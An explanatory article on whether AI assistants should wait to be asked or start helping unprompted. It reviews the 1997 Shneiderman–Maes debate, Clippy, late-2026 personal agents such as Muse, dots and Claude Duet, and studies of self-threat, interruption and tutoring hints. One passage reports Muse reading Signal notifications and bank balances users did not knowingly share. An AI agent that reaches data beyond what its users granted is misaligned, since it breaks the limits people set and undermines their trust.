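# Who Starts the Help: System-Initiated and User-Triggered AI Assistance

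## What it means for an AI system to start the help

An AI assistant is a program that helps a person with tasks such as answering questions, drafting text or monitoring an inbox. In user-triggered help, which designers also call on-demand or reactive help, the person starts the help by asking for it. In system-initiated help, or proactive help, the system starts it without a request at that moment. Both kinds are old. Search engines respond to queries, and spell checkers underline words without being asked. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued since the 1990s about how much initiative a system should take. The argument reached the general public in the autumn of 2026, when several large companies released personal agents, which are assistants that keep running after the app is closed and often write to their users first.

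### One email, three questions

An assistant might be able to read one person's email and calendar. On Tuesday the dentist's office emails to say that Thursday's appointment has moved to four o'clock, when the calendar already shows a client meeting. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* gives a similar case, a rescheduled appointment that clashes with the calendar, as an example of what OpenAI's agents can flag. What triggers the assistant's help, what the system then does, and who set the trigger can each vary separately.

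A trigger is the event that starts the help. Four kinds cover most systems.

| Trigger | In the example | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The person types "does anything clash this week?" | User-triggered |
| Schedule | At seven every morning the assistant compares inbox and calendar and reports | System-initiated, at a known time |
| Inactivity | The dentist's email has gone unanswered for a day, so the assistant brings it up | System-initiated, after a measurable pause |
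| Inference | The assistant reads the email on arrival and estimates that the person would want to know now | System-initiated, on the system's own judgement |

A scheduled report counts as system-initiated even if the person asked for it months ago, because she makes no request on the morning it arrives. She can predict exactly when it will come, so it is much less contentious than the triggers in the rows below it. A pause is easy to measure but harder to interpret, since someone who has not answered the dentist's message may have forgotten or may have phoned instead. Inference can draw on the sender, the wording, the calendar and the person's habits, but with so many inputs she cannot know in advance when it will prompt the system to help.

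Real products mix these. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can respond to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub as well as run at set times, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A rule such as "tell me when the dentist writes" works much like a schedule, except that an event triggers it instead of a set time. When Tom's Guide asked OpenAI why anyone would want an agent when recurring tasks already exist, the company replied that a recurring task reminds a person every Friday to check apartment listings, whereas the agent takes over the search and reports only a match. In such a design, a clock may start the search, but whether the person is notified depends on a judgement of relevance.

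Once the assistant has found the clash, it can stay silent, ask, offer, or provide. Asking means putting a question to the person to learn what she wants ("Is the client meeting fixed?"). Offering means suggesting help and waiting for a yes ("Shall I ask the dentist for another time?"). Providing means delivering the help or acting without waiting. A line in a morning report that points out the clash counts as providing, since the information arrives whether or not she wanted it. So does an email to the dentist in her name, which she cannot unsend. Silence differs from the other three because she never learns that the assistant found something and held it back.

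A system that infers what a person wants needs a rule for deciding whether to do nothing, offer help or act. Often the rule is an action threshold, which sets how likely it must be that the person wants help before the system offers it or acts. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that the person wants the dentist appointment moved. If its threshold is 60 per cent for offering and 95 per cent for acting, it offers to write to the dentist but does not write without the person's agreement. Much of the dispute concerns where to set such thresholds, and one school of thought would recalculate them each time from the expected benefit of helping and the disruption caused by interrupting.

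The user, her employer's administrator, or the developer may set the trigger, or the system may set it itself from what it has learned. Two people can receive the same report at seven in the morning, one because she asked for it and the other because it is the product's default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. An adjustable trigger lets the user set its conditions, for instance "mention an unanswered email after two days". By contrast, in an always-on mode the system watches continuously and may step in at any time.

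### Adaptive and adaptable systems

Suppose the person dismisses three alerts in a row about private appointments. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour based on what it observes, so it might raise its threshold for such alerts. An adaptable system changes only when the user changes it, so the alerts continue until she turns them off in the settings. Adaptive systems save her that work, but she may not notice the change or know why it happened. Adaptable systems stay predictable but rely on her to find and change the right setting.

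Learning from dismissals also has a gap. Dismissals are selective feedback, meaning feedback that exists only for the moments when the system stepped in. If the assistant had not mentioned the clash and the person had then missed the dentist appointment, it would usually have recorded nothing. This gap matters to the argument that adaptive assistants are prone to a drift toward intervention, a gradual fall in the action threshold that nobody chose.

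A system can be both adaptive and adaptable if it learns and lets the user correct what it has learned. Current products differ in how much correction they allow. Users of Meta's agent Muse can see and edit what it remembers, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called dots, also build up a memory, but when they launched in September 2026, users could not view or edit single items in it. Search Engine Journal reported that users could only reset the dot, which deletes its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks.

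### The 1997 debate and the Office Assistant

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question at two user interface conferences in early 1997. The magazine *interactions* published the exchange later that year as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. He argued that people want to feel in command of a tool and responsible for what they do with it, and that a program that acts on guesses about them undermines both. He thought better displays would let people handle large amounts of information themselves.

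Maes replied that computers had spread from trained specialists to everybody, that the information on them changed by the minute, and that nobody could attend to all of it by hand. She argued that people would have to delegate some of the work to software agents, which are programs that use information about a user's habits to act on the user's behalf while the user does something else. Maes regarded agents as an addition to direct manipulation, not a replacement for it.

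Her own earlier work shows that there was a lot of middle ground between the two positions. A mail agent she described in 1994 monitored how its user filed and deleted messages, then predicted what the user would do with the next one and assigned the prediction a confidence level. The agent suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and carried it out if its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold. The user set both thresholds. In present terms, this was an adaptive system with adjustable thresholds, and it already distinguished offering help from providing it.

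Microsoft had by then released a much cruder design to far more people. The Office Assistant arrived with Office 97 as an animated character, by default a paperclip officially called Clippit and soon known as Clippy. When someone typed "Dear" and a name, it appeared, said that they seemed to be writing a letter, and offered help. On the scheme above, the trigger was a weak inference, the system offered help without acting, and Microsoft had set the trigger for everyone. The idea drew on Lumiere, a Microsoft research project led by Eric Horvitz that used a person's actions to estimate how likely they were to need help. The shipped version dropped the prototype's lasting user profiles, so it had little means of telling a beginner from an experienced letter writer.

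People complained for years that it was intrusive. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, with an advertising campaign that made fun of the character, and removed it from Office 2007. Microsoft said in 2001 that the software had become easy enough to use without it, which can be true even if the users' complaints were too. Clippy, which designers still cite as evidence against system-initiated help in general, is weak evidence because it combined poor inference, a talking cartoon and an on-by-default setting. It does show that an interruption can be unwelcome even when the system only offers help and doesn't act.

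### Personal agents in late 2026

Large companies now sell assistants that can read a real inbox and act on what they find. Meta's Muse, released in the United States in September 2026, works toward goals that a person has given it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it also remembers enough about people to make unprompted suggestions. Once the person with the dentist's email connects her account, Meta says, Muse can review her mail proactively and tell her about anything important, so by letting it read her mail she also lets it raise things unprompted. The launch announcement mentions no setting that turns off the unprompted suggestions, which suggests they come as part of the product.

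Muse has an approval setting. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* reports that the default is "ask for some actions" and that users can switch to "always ask". Meta says purchases need the user's approval every time, whatever the setting. Like the permission settings of coding agents, these controls govern what the system may do once it has started. They don't determine what starts it, so an assistant that asks before every email can still start every conversation.

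OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, at first for business customers and individual subscribers paying $100 a month or more, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. On 2 December it extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask", though a dot is allowed to do less unasked than this phrase suggests. The company's help pages, quoted by Search Engine Journal, describe "proactive research", in which a dot reads connected sources and saves private notes. These research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users can loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own through Custom Rules, but those rules cannot lift the limits on proactive research. A dot could therefore find the dentist clash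 overnight and note it, but writing to the dentist would fall under the ordinary rules for actions.

The help text describes proactive research as normal behaviour for a dot. An individual subscriber has to set up the dot before it does any of this research, and can pause it at any time. In ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, dots were off by default at launch. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that they become available by default from 18 November 2026, seven weeks after launch, unless the administrator opts out. This default only gives members access, and each member still has to create a personal dot.

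Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, open to paying subscribers in the United States through a waitlist. Every morning it reviews email and calendar and sends a briefing, sometimes with draft replies, and during the day it follows up on inactive threads, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). It also checks connected accounts every few hours and is meant to write only when something needs attention. Duet thus combines a schedule, an inactivity trigger and inference. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes Anthropic's reason for the interval, which is that nonstop checking would use up a subscriber's plan limits much faster. Computing cost, rather than the person's attention, therefore determines how often Duet checks.

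Users choose to join the waitlist, but after that the briefing and the checks are standard. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* notes that apps a subscriber has already connected to Claude carry over to Duet, so someone who linked her email for another purpose may have little left to switch on. Anthropic also says that users will be able to set how often Duet messages them and on what topics, which would make the trigger adjustable. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic concedes the agent can misjudge urgency. Because Duet messages users based on its own estimate of urgency, such a misjudgment is an error in the trigger, and asking for approval before acting does not catch it.

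According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, Google describes its Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent", and startups have also entered the market, including Instinct, which raised $1 billion in its latest funding round. A label like "24/7" indicates how long an agent runs, but not how often it starts something nobody requested. An earlier, narrower Google feature, Magic Cue, came to Pixel 10 phones in August 2025 and can display a flight booking when the owner phones the airline.

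Some early users of Muse, Meta's AI agent, could not tell who had set the trigger for its actions, or whether anyone had. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, published in The Straits Times, presents Reuters' findings from more than two dozen internal posts about the agent's undesired actions, many from a feedback group for Meta employees. One man's regular message about fishing weather and tides arrived with two bank balances added, though he had never shared a bank account with Muse. Muse also reminded a woman to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she was sure she had not given it access to those messages. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

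Meta called these isolated incidents. Its spokesman said that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations, text that the model had made up, and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Posts from a group that exists to collect complaints cannot show how common the problem is. But Reuters reproduced the access to Signal messages, working with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, so that access was not a hallucination. The tests could not establish whether the woman had at some point tapped through a permission screen without taking it in.

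## The case for help only on request

An assistant that waits to be asked would not have told a Muse user to answer her sister on Signal. People who favour waiting argue that a request is the best evidence a system can get that a user wants help, because only the user knows what she is doing and whether she minds stopping. They also make three arguments that would apply even if the system guessed the user's needs correctly. People value control over their own affairs for its own sake, unrequested help can make them think less of themselves, and an interruption breaks concentration even when its content is useful.

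### The value of control

In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman assumed that people want to feel in command of a tool. Economists have tried to measure how much people value something similar, making their own decisions. This is hard to measure because whoever holds a decision usually gets better results from it, so people may want to keep it out of ordinary self-interest.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two motives with a two-part experiment. In the first part, one participant could choose a project for herself and a partner, or let the partner choose. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in before she would hand over the choice. At that level of effort, keeping the choice and handing it over were worth the same to her, and each option amounted to a lottery with known chances of known payoffs. In the second part,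 the experimenters offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and found out what sum of money she would accept in place of each. A large majority of participants priced the lottery from handing over the choice above the lottery from keeping it, so they must have valued the right to decide in itself.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) asked why people pay to make a decision themselves. They distinguished freedom (my preferences determine my outcome), power (my preferences determine yours) and interference (your preferences determine mine). In their experiment, one member of a pair bid for the right to make a choice that affected both, and the partner made the choice if the bid failed. They varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference the right brought, and measured each bidder's attitude to risk separately to subtract its effect. On average,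 bidders valued the right itself at about 20 per cent of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of between 56 and 77 per cent of bidders, depending on the analysis, while the evidence that people enjoyed freedom or power was weak.

That result supports waiting to be asked, since unrequested help is a form of interference, but it may not hold generally. *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) found that most participants would not pay to reduce other people's interference in their earnings when doing so had no practical benefit. The minority who would pay gave up a meaningful part of their earnings.

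It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to software. The interference came from another person with his own preferences. Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss an earlier experiment in which people demanded a larger premium for relying on a partner who acted with full intention than on a randomising device. People might therefore mind an assistant less if they see it as a mechanism, and more if they see a company's interests behind it. The other party in these games also made the final choice, whereas an assistant that only offers help leaves that choice to the user. The experiments therefore count much more against providing help unasked than against offering it.

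Psychologists have studied control closer to the moment of action through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. When asked about this feeling directly, people may report what they know about who did what instead of what they felt. An indirect measure uses intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement.

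*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used two measures of people's sense of control in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft blocked the way. At the lowest of four levels of automation, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. The system chose the heading at the second level, also entered it at the third, and also engaged it at the fourth, where the participant only watched. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. After every nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

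With each step up in automation, estimated delays grew longer and ratings fell, although the effect on estimated delays was not significant when the true gap was only 0.75 seconds. The two measures had a strong negative correlation within individuals, averaging −0.84. The second-highest level resembles an offer that the user approves, since the system prepared everything and the participant pressed the button. Participants felt less responsible for the outcome at this level than when they had chosen the heading themselves, which suggests that approving a proposal does not feel the same as deciding. But the system detected the conflict at all four levels, so the experiment varied how much of the work the system did, not who started it. Its support for waiting for the user to ask is therefore indirect.

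More automation can sometimes strengthen people's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people followed a moving target with a joystick while the system took over varying shares of the steering. Their sense of agency rose with automation and began to decline only above 90 per cent. These participants kept steering throughout, whereas those in the flight simulator gave single commands, which may explain the different results.

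People's accounts of what they would delegate also leave room for a system that starts tasks itself. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In written answers, though, many respondents were happy for an agent to do much of the work if they kept involvement, oversight or the final say, and a person can have the final say over a task that the system started.

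### The psychological cost of unrequested help

When a colleague steps in unasked, the person being helped may feel that the colleague thinks they are incapable, even if the colleague is right about the problem. Psychologists call this self-threat, an experience that challenges someone's sense of competence. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether an AI assistant has the same effect. They ran two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. Participants read a vignette, a short description of a situation, and answered questions about it, but did not use an assistant themselves.

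In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team, a task whose result other people would judge. Some read that a message from ChatGPT popped up as they worked, saying "Hey, let me help you with this" and telling them to upload the data so it could work on ideas for the next project meeting. Others read that they had opened ChatGPT themselves and typed "Hey, can you help me with this?", and that it had agreed. The rest read nearly the same messages, but exchanged over Microsoft Teams with a colleague named Taylor instead of ChatGPT.

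The second experiment had 571 participants, and the researchers registered its plan in advance. It used a PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI to compare requested help with two kinds of unrequested help. In the offering version, the pop-up ended with "Would you like me to proceed?" In the providing version, it read "Hey, I took the liberty of helping you with this" and came with a draft presentation.

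Harari and Amir measured self-threat by asking participants how far they agreed with five statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements were that the helper made them question their competence, challenged their ability, challenged their status, and made them anxious, and that they would probably lose status for having used its ideas. They also asked how willing participants were to accept the help, how useful they expected it to be, and whether they would recommend that their company keep using the technology.

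| Helper and kind of help | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Experiment 1: colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Experiment 2: PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Experiment 2: PPointAI, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
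| Experiment 2: PPointAI, provided | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in both experiments, but for AI the effect was small. In the first experiment, whether the help was requested accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in self-threat (a partial eta squared of 0.061), and most of that came from Taylor. For ChatGPT alone the figure was 0.8 per cent, a difference of a third of a point on the seven-point scale. In the second experiment, the three versions accounted for 2.2 per cent. Every average in the table is below 3, and the scale's midpoint is 4, so participants generally disagreed that the helper threatened them, even when they hadn't requested the help.

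Waiting for a request also removes only part of the threat. Even when people had asked for help, they found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor by 0.54 points, a wider gap than the 0.33 points between unrequested and requested help from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for help feels acceptable because people expect to return favours, an expectation that does not apply to software in the same way.

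Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. Each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second. By a rough calculation from these figures, self-threat explains about a quarter of the fall in willingness when ChatGPT helped unasked, and around two-fifths of the fall when PPointAI offered help. The rest must have other causes, perhaps annoyance or doubt that the help would be any good. The link between threat and unwillingness is a correlation, because the experimenters assigned the kind of help at random but could not assign how threatened people felt.

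Offering help and providing it did not differ significantly (p = 0.518), and the offer scored slightly higher on threat. Harari and Amir had expected an offer to feel less threatening, since it leaves the user a choice. They conclude that a confirmation step may do little once someone has experienced the help as unsolicited. A non-significant difference does not prove that the two are equal, and the result concerns only feelings. Participants could also have deleted the draft presentation, whereas an email that an assistant sends in someone's name cannot be taken back.

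Other experiments suggest when the effect is likely to be larger. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers and found that help the system started increased self-threat only when the system was more competent than the developer. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found a larger increase when the task mattered to people's identity. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined writing code for a new feature, and those who received proactive help lost more of the self-esteem they drew from being competent. An unrequested rewrite of a programmer's code should therefore be more threatening than a reminder about a dentist appointment. If Adam and colleagues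 are right, the problem will also grow as AI systems surpass more people at their own jobs.

### Interruption and concentration

An interruption makes a person set her task aside, deal with something else and find her place again, whereas she can try to ignore a distraction such as a loud conversation nearby. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarises the usual findings that people often forget to return to the first task, and that when they do return they take longer and make more errors. However, *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, cites work in which people finished interrupted tasks faster but with more stress and effort, which an employer who measured only output would miss.

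Estimates of the time lost to an interruption range from half a second to an hour because they measure different things. In a laboratory experiment, *Opportune moments for task interruptions* measured how much slower people were at the first step after an interruption, and found delays of 485 to 639 milliseconds depending on where in the task the interruption came. *EditFlow* (2026) repeats a much-quoted average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds for software developers to fully resume their original task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites 10 to 15 minutes for fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. Both 2026 papers take these figures from earlier research. The time before someone fully resumes a task can also include time spent on other tasks, so it is a poor measure of how long refocusing takes.

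The case for waiting until the user asks holds even without the large figures, as long as some moments are worse for help than others and the user can tell which. A developer can then ask for help at the end of a function instead of in the middle of a line. *EditFlow* cites interviews in which professional and novice programmers described frustration, lost focus and exhaustion when tools flooded the screen with suggestions they had not asked for.

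Asking for help is also an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. A programmer who stops to work out and type a question has broken her own concentration. The argument about interruption also has little force against help that arrives between tasks, such as Claude Duet's morning briefing, which need not interrupt anything if its user reads it over breakfast.

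### Objections and replies

Harari and Amir acknowledge that the effects they found with imagined pop-ups may differ in size and persistence in real systems that people use every day. Defenders of waiting can reply that people also react badly when they actually receive unrequested help. *Receiving instrumental support at work* (2003) reports an experiment in which 48 temporary administrative workers received help they had not asked for. The help affected how they felt about themselves and the interaction, and it produced physiological reactions. The exception was help with a problem that the worker could not solve, which had a neutral effect. *When help is not wanted*, a survey-based study, found that employees who were offered unwanted help reported more frustration of their needs for autonomy and competence and had more trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day.

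The helpers in both cases were people. Since unrequested help from Taylor raised self-threat three times as much as unrequested help from ChatGPT, evidence about colleagues probably overstates the problem for software.

In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan ran a school experiment with 72 pupils aged 12 to 14 who were practising algebra with tutoring software. Each pupil worked on one topic with hints available at the press of a button and on another with a hint that appeared after every wrong answer, and took a short test before and after each topic. Among the 61 who completed both topics, scores rose by about 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 with automatic hints. The effect size was 0.35 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.74. The experiment measured results in real use, but it lasted only one class period. Giving a hint after every error is also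 crude, and a system that timed its hints better might have produced larger gains.

The pupils had also used the hint button all year, while the automatic hints were new to them and perhaps confusing. People may get used to unrequested help, in which case a one-off experiment will overstate its drawbacks. Defenders of help only on request can reply that users complained about the Office Assistant for years, and that people often get used to pop-ups by learning to dismiss them unread, even the important ones. Neither point shows that self-threat lasts. Only a study that followed the same users over time could do so, and Harari and Amir call for one.

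The most serious problem with waiting for a request is that some people do not know they need help. Someone who has not noticed that her dentist appointment now clashes with a client meeting cannot ask about it. Stuck pupils also often avoid hints, and research that Razzaq and Heffernan cite classed 72 per cent of pupils' actions in one tutoring system as unproductive help-seeking.

Defenders can reply that, in the same school experiment, pupils who rarely asked for hints did no better with automatic ones, though they were the group that automatic hints should have helped most. But this group had only about 30 pupils, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Razzaq and Heffernan themselves think that some of these pupils may have gained from being shown a hint.

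A better reply is that people can ask for help in advance. The dentist's patient can tell her assistant to check for clashes every morning, and because she set that schedule herself, she gives up little control. Shneiderman's remedy of better displays would also work here, since a calendar that shows overlapping appointments in red lets her see the clash herself.

Both remedies work only if the user or a designer has foreseen the kind of problem. A patient who doesn't know that two of her medicines interact will not set up a rule about it. Defenders of waiting must then either accept that she comes to harm or make an exception for serious cases, which requires someone, perhaps the system, to judge which cases are serious. The experiment with administrative workers gives them some reason to accept the exception, because people no longer reacted badly to imposed help when they could not have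 managed alone.

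## The case for help that the system starts

The patient with interacting medicines is an extreme case, but people who want assistants to step in unasked think milder versions are common. They argue that silence, unlike a request, isn't good evidence of whether someone wants help. She may not have noticed the problem, may not know that the assistant can solve it, or may think asking is more trouble than it's worth.

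Supporters of system-initiated help can also accept much of the case for waiting, including a slight increase in self-threat, because declining an unwanted offer takes the user only a few seconds, while going without help can harm her far more. On this view, requiring an assistant to always wait exposes people to larger harms that they wouldn't notice in order to spare them small, noticeable ones.

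### Why people do not ask

Asking an assistant for help takes work, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, divide into two parts. The user has to bring the assistant her material, for instance by copying a file into the chat, and then describe what she wants. They cite earlier research in which people spent a lot of time writing prompts for ChatGPT and disliked being slowed down by it, and in which programmers struggled to find a prompt that got the response they wanted. If a problem is small, asking can take more effort than the answer is worth, so a sensible person never asks. An assistant that can read the file saves the user from copying it, even if it waits for a request, but only an assistant that starts the help can also save her from describing what she wants.

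Users also have a poor idea of what a general assistant can do. A word processor lists its functions in menus, but a chat assistant shows an empty box. One programmer in Chen and colleagues' experiment "really wasn't sure what to ask for" when the assistant waited for questions. Another said the version that made suggestions had proposed things they would not have known to request, such as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Assistants' abilities also change with each new model, but someone who got a bad result on a task a year ago may never try it again.

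Some help is worthless if it comes late. An email to the dentist on Tuesday can fix the clash with the client meeting, but by four o'clock on Thursday it is too late to fix. Several participants in the programming experiment valued suggestions because these let them correct an error before building more code on top of it. People usually ask for help after they notice a problem, so an assistant that waits to be asked will often be late even if it answers instantly.

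### Help avoidance in tutoring software

People who could benefit from help sometimes choose not to seek it, which researchers call help avoidance. The best-documented cases come from tutoring software, which records every step a student takes and every press of the hint button. Researchers also describe the opposite, help abuse, in which students use hints to get through problems they could have solved alone.

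In *Avoiding Help Avoidance*, Maniktala, Cody and colleagues (2020) studied undergraduates at North Carolina State University doing homework in Deep Thought, a program for constructing logical proofs. Students could request a hint at any time during the training problems, but on average they did so less than once per problem. Those who had done badly on an initial test requested no more hints than the others. The paper cites earlier research in which some novice programmers doubted the system's help would be useful and others wanted to work independently.

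Students can ignore unrequested hints, so these don't automatically solve the problem. In the experiment, one group received the hints as text below the workspace after a minute of inactivity and worked through 63 per cent of them. The other group received them as partly finished steps inside the proof and worked through 93 per cent. Among students with weak starting scores, those who received partly finished steps took 36 minutes on the final test, compared with 53 minutes for those who received text, and wrote shorter proofs. The two kinds of hint also differed in timing and number, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

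The researchers had deliberately made the partly finished steps look like a compulsory part of the exercise. That is easier to defend in a course that students have to pass than in an adult's personal assistant, especially for someone who avoids its help because they prefer to do things themselves.

That experiment had no group that received hints only on request. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) included one. Its 123 students had ten days to complete the same kind of homework, and all of them could request hints during training. In one group, Deep Thought also gave a hint whenever a model built from earlier students' work predicted that the next step would be unproductive. The final test had no hints. Among the 111 students who finished, those who had received unrequested hints took an average of 18 minutes on the test, compared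 with 29 minutes for those who had received hints only on request. The first group's proofs were also more efficient, scoring 0.71 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is best.

Students who received hints only on request asked for 14 each during training. Students in the other group, who also received unrequested hints, got 34 each. They had requested only 6 of these, and they worked through 89 per cent of the rest. This suggests that students were able to use far more help than they asked for. The experiment measured performance, not whether students liked the hints.

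Razzaq and Heffernan's school experiment suggested the opposite, but its automatic hints followed every wrong answer, whereas this version of Deep Thought tried to predict when a student needed one. Indiscriminate hints also did badly in Deep Thought. In two earlier semesters, it gave unrequested hints at random moments, and students who received more of them tended to take longer on the final test. The argument from help avoidance therefore supports offering help when the system detects that someone is stuck, but gives little support for simply offering help frequently.

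### Two experiments with programmers

Chen and colleagues tested whether unrequested suggestions help people who are trying to finish a task rather than learn. Each of 61 university students spent 20 minutes programming with a chat assistant that waited for questions and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that the student could open, copy or delete. The assistant did not change the code by itself.

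The researchers divided the students among three versions. The basic version showed three suggestions when the student paused, no more often than every 20 seconds, and also reacted when the code produced an error. The second added a preview of how each suggestion would change the code. The third had no preview, waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time. The researchers measured performance by the share of automatic tests each student's code passed, and satisfaction by a survey at the end.

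| Version | Students | Increase in tests passed | Preferred it to the assistant that waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic suggestions | 21 | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 20 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 20 | 11.6% | 45% |

All three improvements were statistically significant. Students who received frequent suggestions gained about as much as those with the preview, but fewer than half preferred the assistant that had helped them, and some called it distracting or annoying. They opened more suggestions than students with the basic version but copied fewer into their code.

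The experiment probably overstates the benefit of unprompted suggestions. The assistant that made them could read the student's code, while the one that waited to be asked could not, so students had to paste in anything they wanted it to use. One participant called the waiting assistant "pretty useless" because it lacked context. Some of the gain, perhaps much of it, may therefore have come from access to the code, which an assistant that waits to be asked could also have.

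A smaller experiment separates the two better. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant called Codellaborator and gave 18 computer science students three versions of it, all using the same GPT-4 model and basic instructions. One version responded only to the student's messages and to comments in the code. Another also started conversations and edited the code unasked, for instance after the student ran the program. The third, full version did the same, but showed what it was doing with a visible cursor and attached its conversations to the relevant lines. Each student had up to 30 minutes per task, in a session of about 90 minutes. The researchers measured performance and asked students about their experience.

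Students finished the tasks in just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions, though with only 18 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in speed. Pu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that system-initiated help made students more efficient, partly because several students felt that it did and partly because students spent less time on each response. They took an average of 34.5 seconds to read and make sense of a response when the assistant only answered requests, compared with 19.8 and 18.7 seconds in the two versions that offered help unasked.

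The assistant also produced many more responses when it could start the conversation. The researchers timed 175 responses in the version that waited, 364 in the version that stepped in without a visible cursor, and 314 in the full version. At each version's average time per response, this works out to about 5.6, 6.7 and 5.4 minutes of reading per student. Students spent less time on each response but read more of them, which may be why they did not finish sooner.

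The increase in disruption was much clearer. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the waiting version 1.56 for disruption, the version without a cursor 4.61 and the full version 3.78. The difference between the last two was not significant, so the evidence that a visible cursor makes interruptions more bearable comes mainly from the interviews. Of the 398 times the assistant stepped in, students used its help 53 per cent of the time, ignored it 35 per cent and found it disruptive 12 per cent.

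Some students also felt the finished code was less their own, and several worried that they or others would not understand it well enough to maintain it. Other students were glad to leave the typing to the assistant and concentrate on the design. They wanted help most when a program had just failed, and one student complained that the version that waited to be asked gave no feedback then.

### Writing and emotional support

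Writers can't test a suggestion the way programmers can by running their code. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, paired 15 people writing story outlines with 15 others who played the AI. These operators watched the writer's face and screen, listened to the writer thinking aloud, and chose when to send a suggestion. Most suggestions came from a language model, and the operators mainly filtered them. Each writer completed two 45-minute sessions, one with ready-made next sentences as suggestions and the other with questions or ideas about the plot.

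The researchers measured writing speed and collected ratings of satisfaction and control. In the period after a suggestion, writers typed 1.2 times as fast as their session average, not counting text they accepted from the AI. Eight of the 15 writers said that suggestions helped when they were stuck.

Both sessions included unrequested suggestions, so the study can't show that writers did better than they would have with help on request. Operators also looked for moments when the writer was stuck, and a stuck writer will usually speed up again eventually, even without a suggestion. This could account for part of the increase. The operators could also watch the writer's face and hear her think aloud, which few current products can do.

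The study is more useful for deciding what kind of help the system should start. Writers felt more in control, and more that the story was theirs, when they received ideas instead of finished sentences, though they also reported more mental effort and time pressure. They were most satisfied when they thought the AI had contributed a moderate amount. Help could also become useless quickly, because writers had often moved on to the next sentence before a suggestion arrived. One writer said that most of the plot ideas came too late to use.

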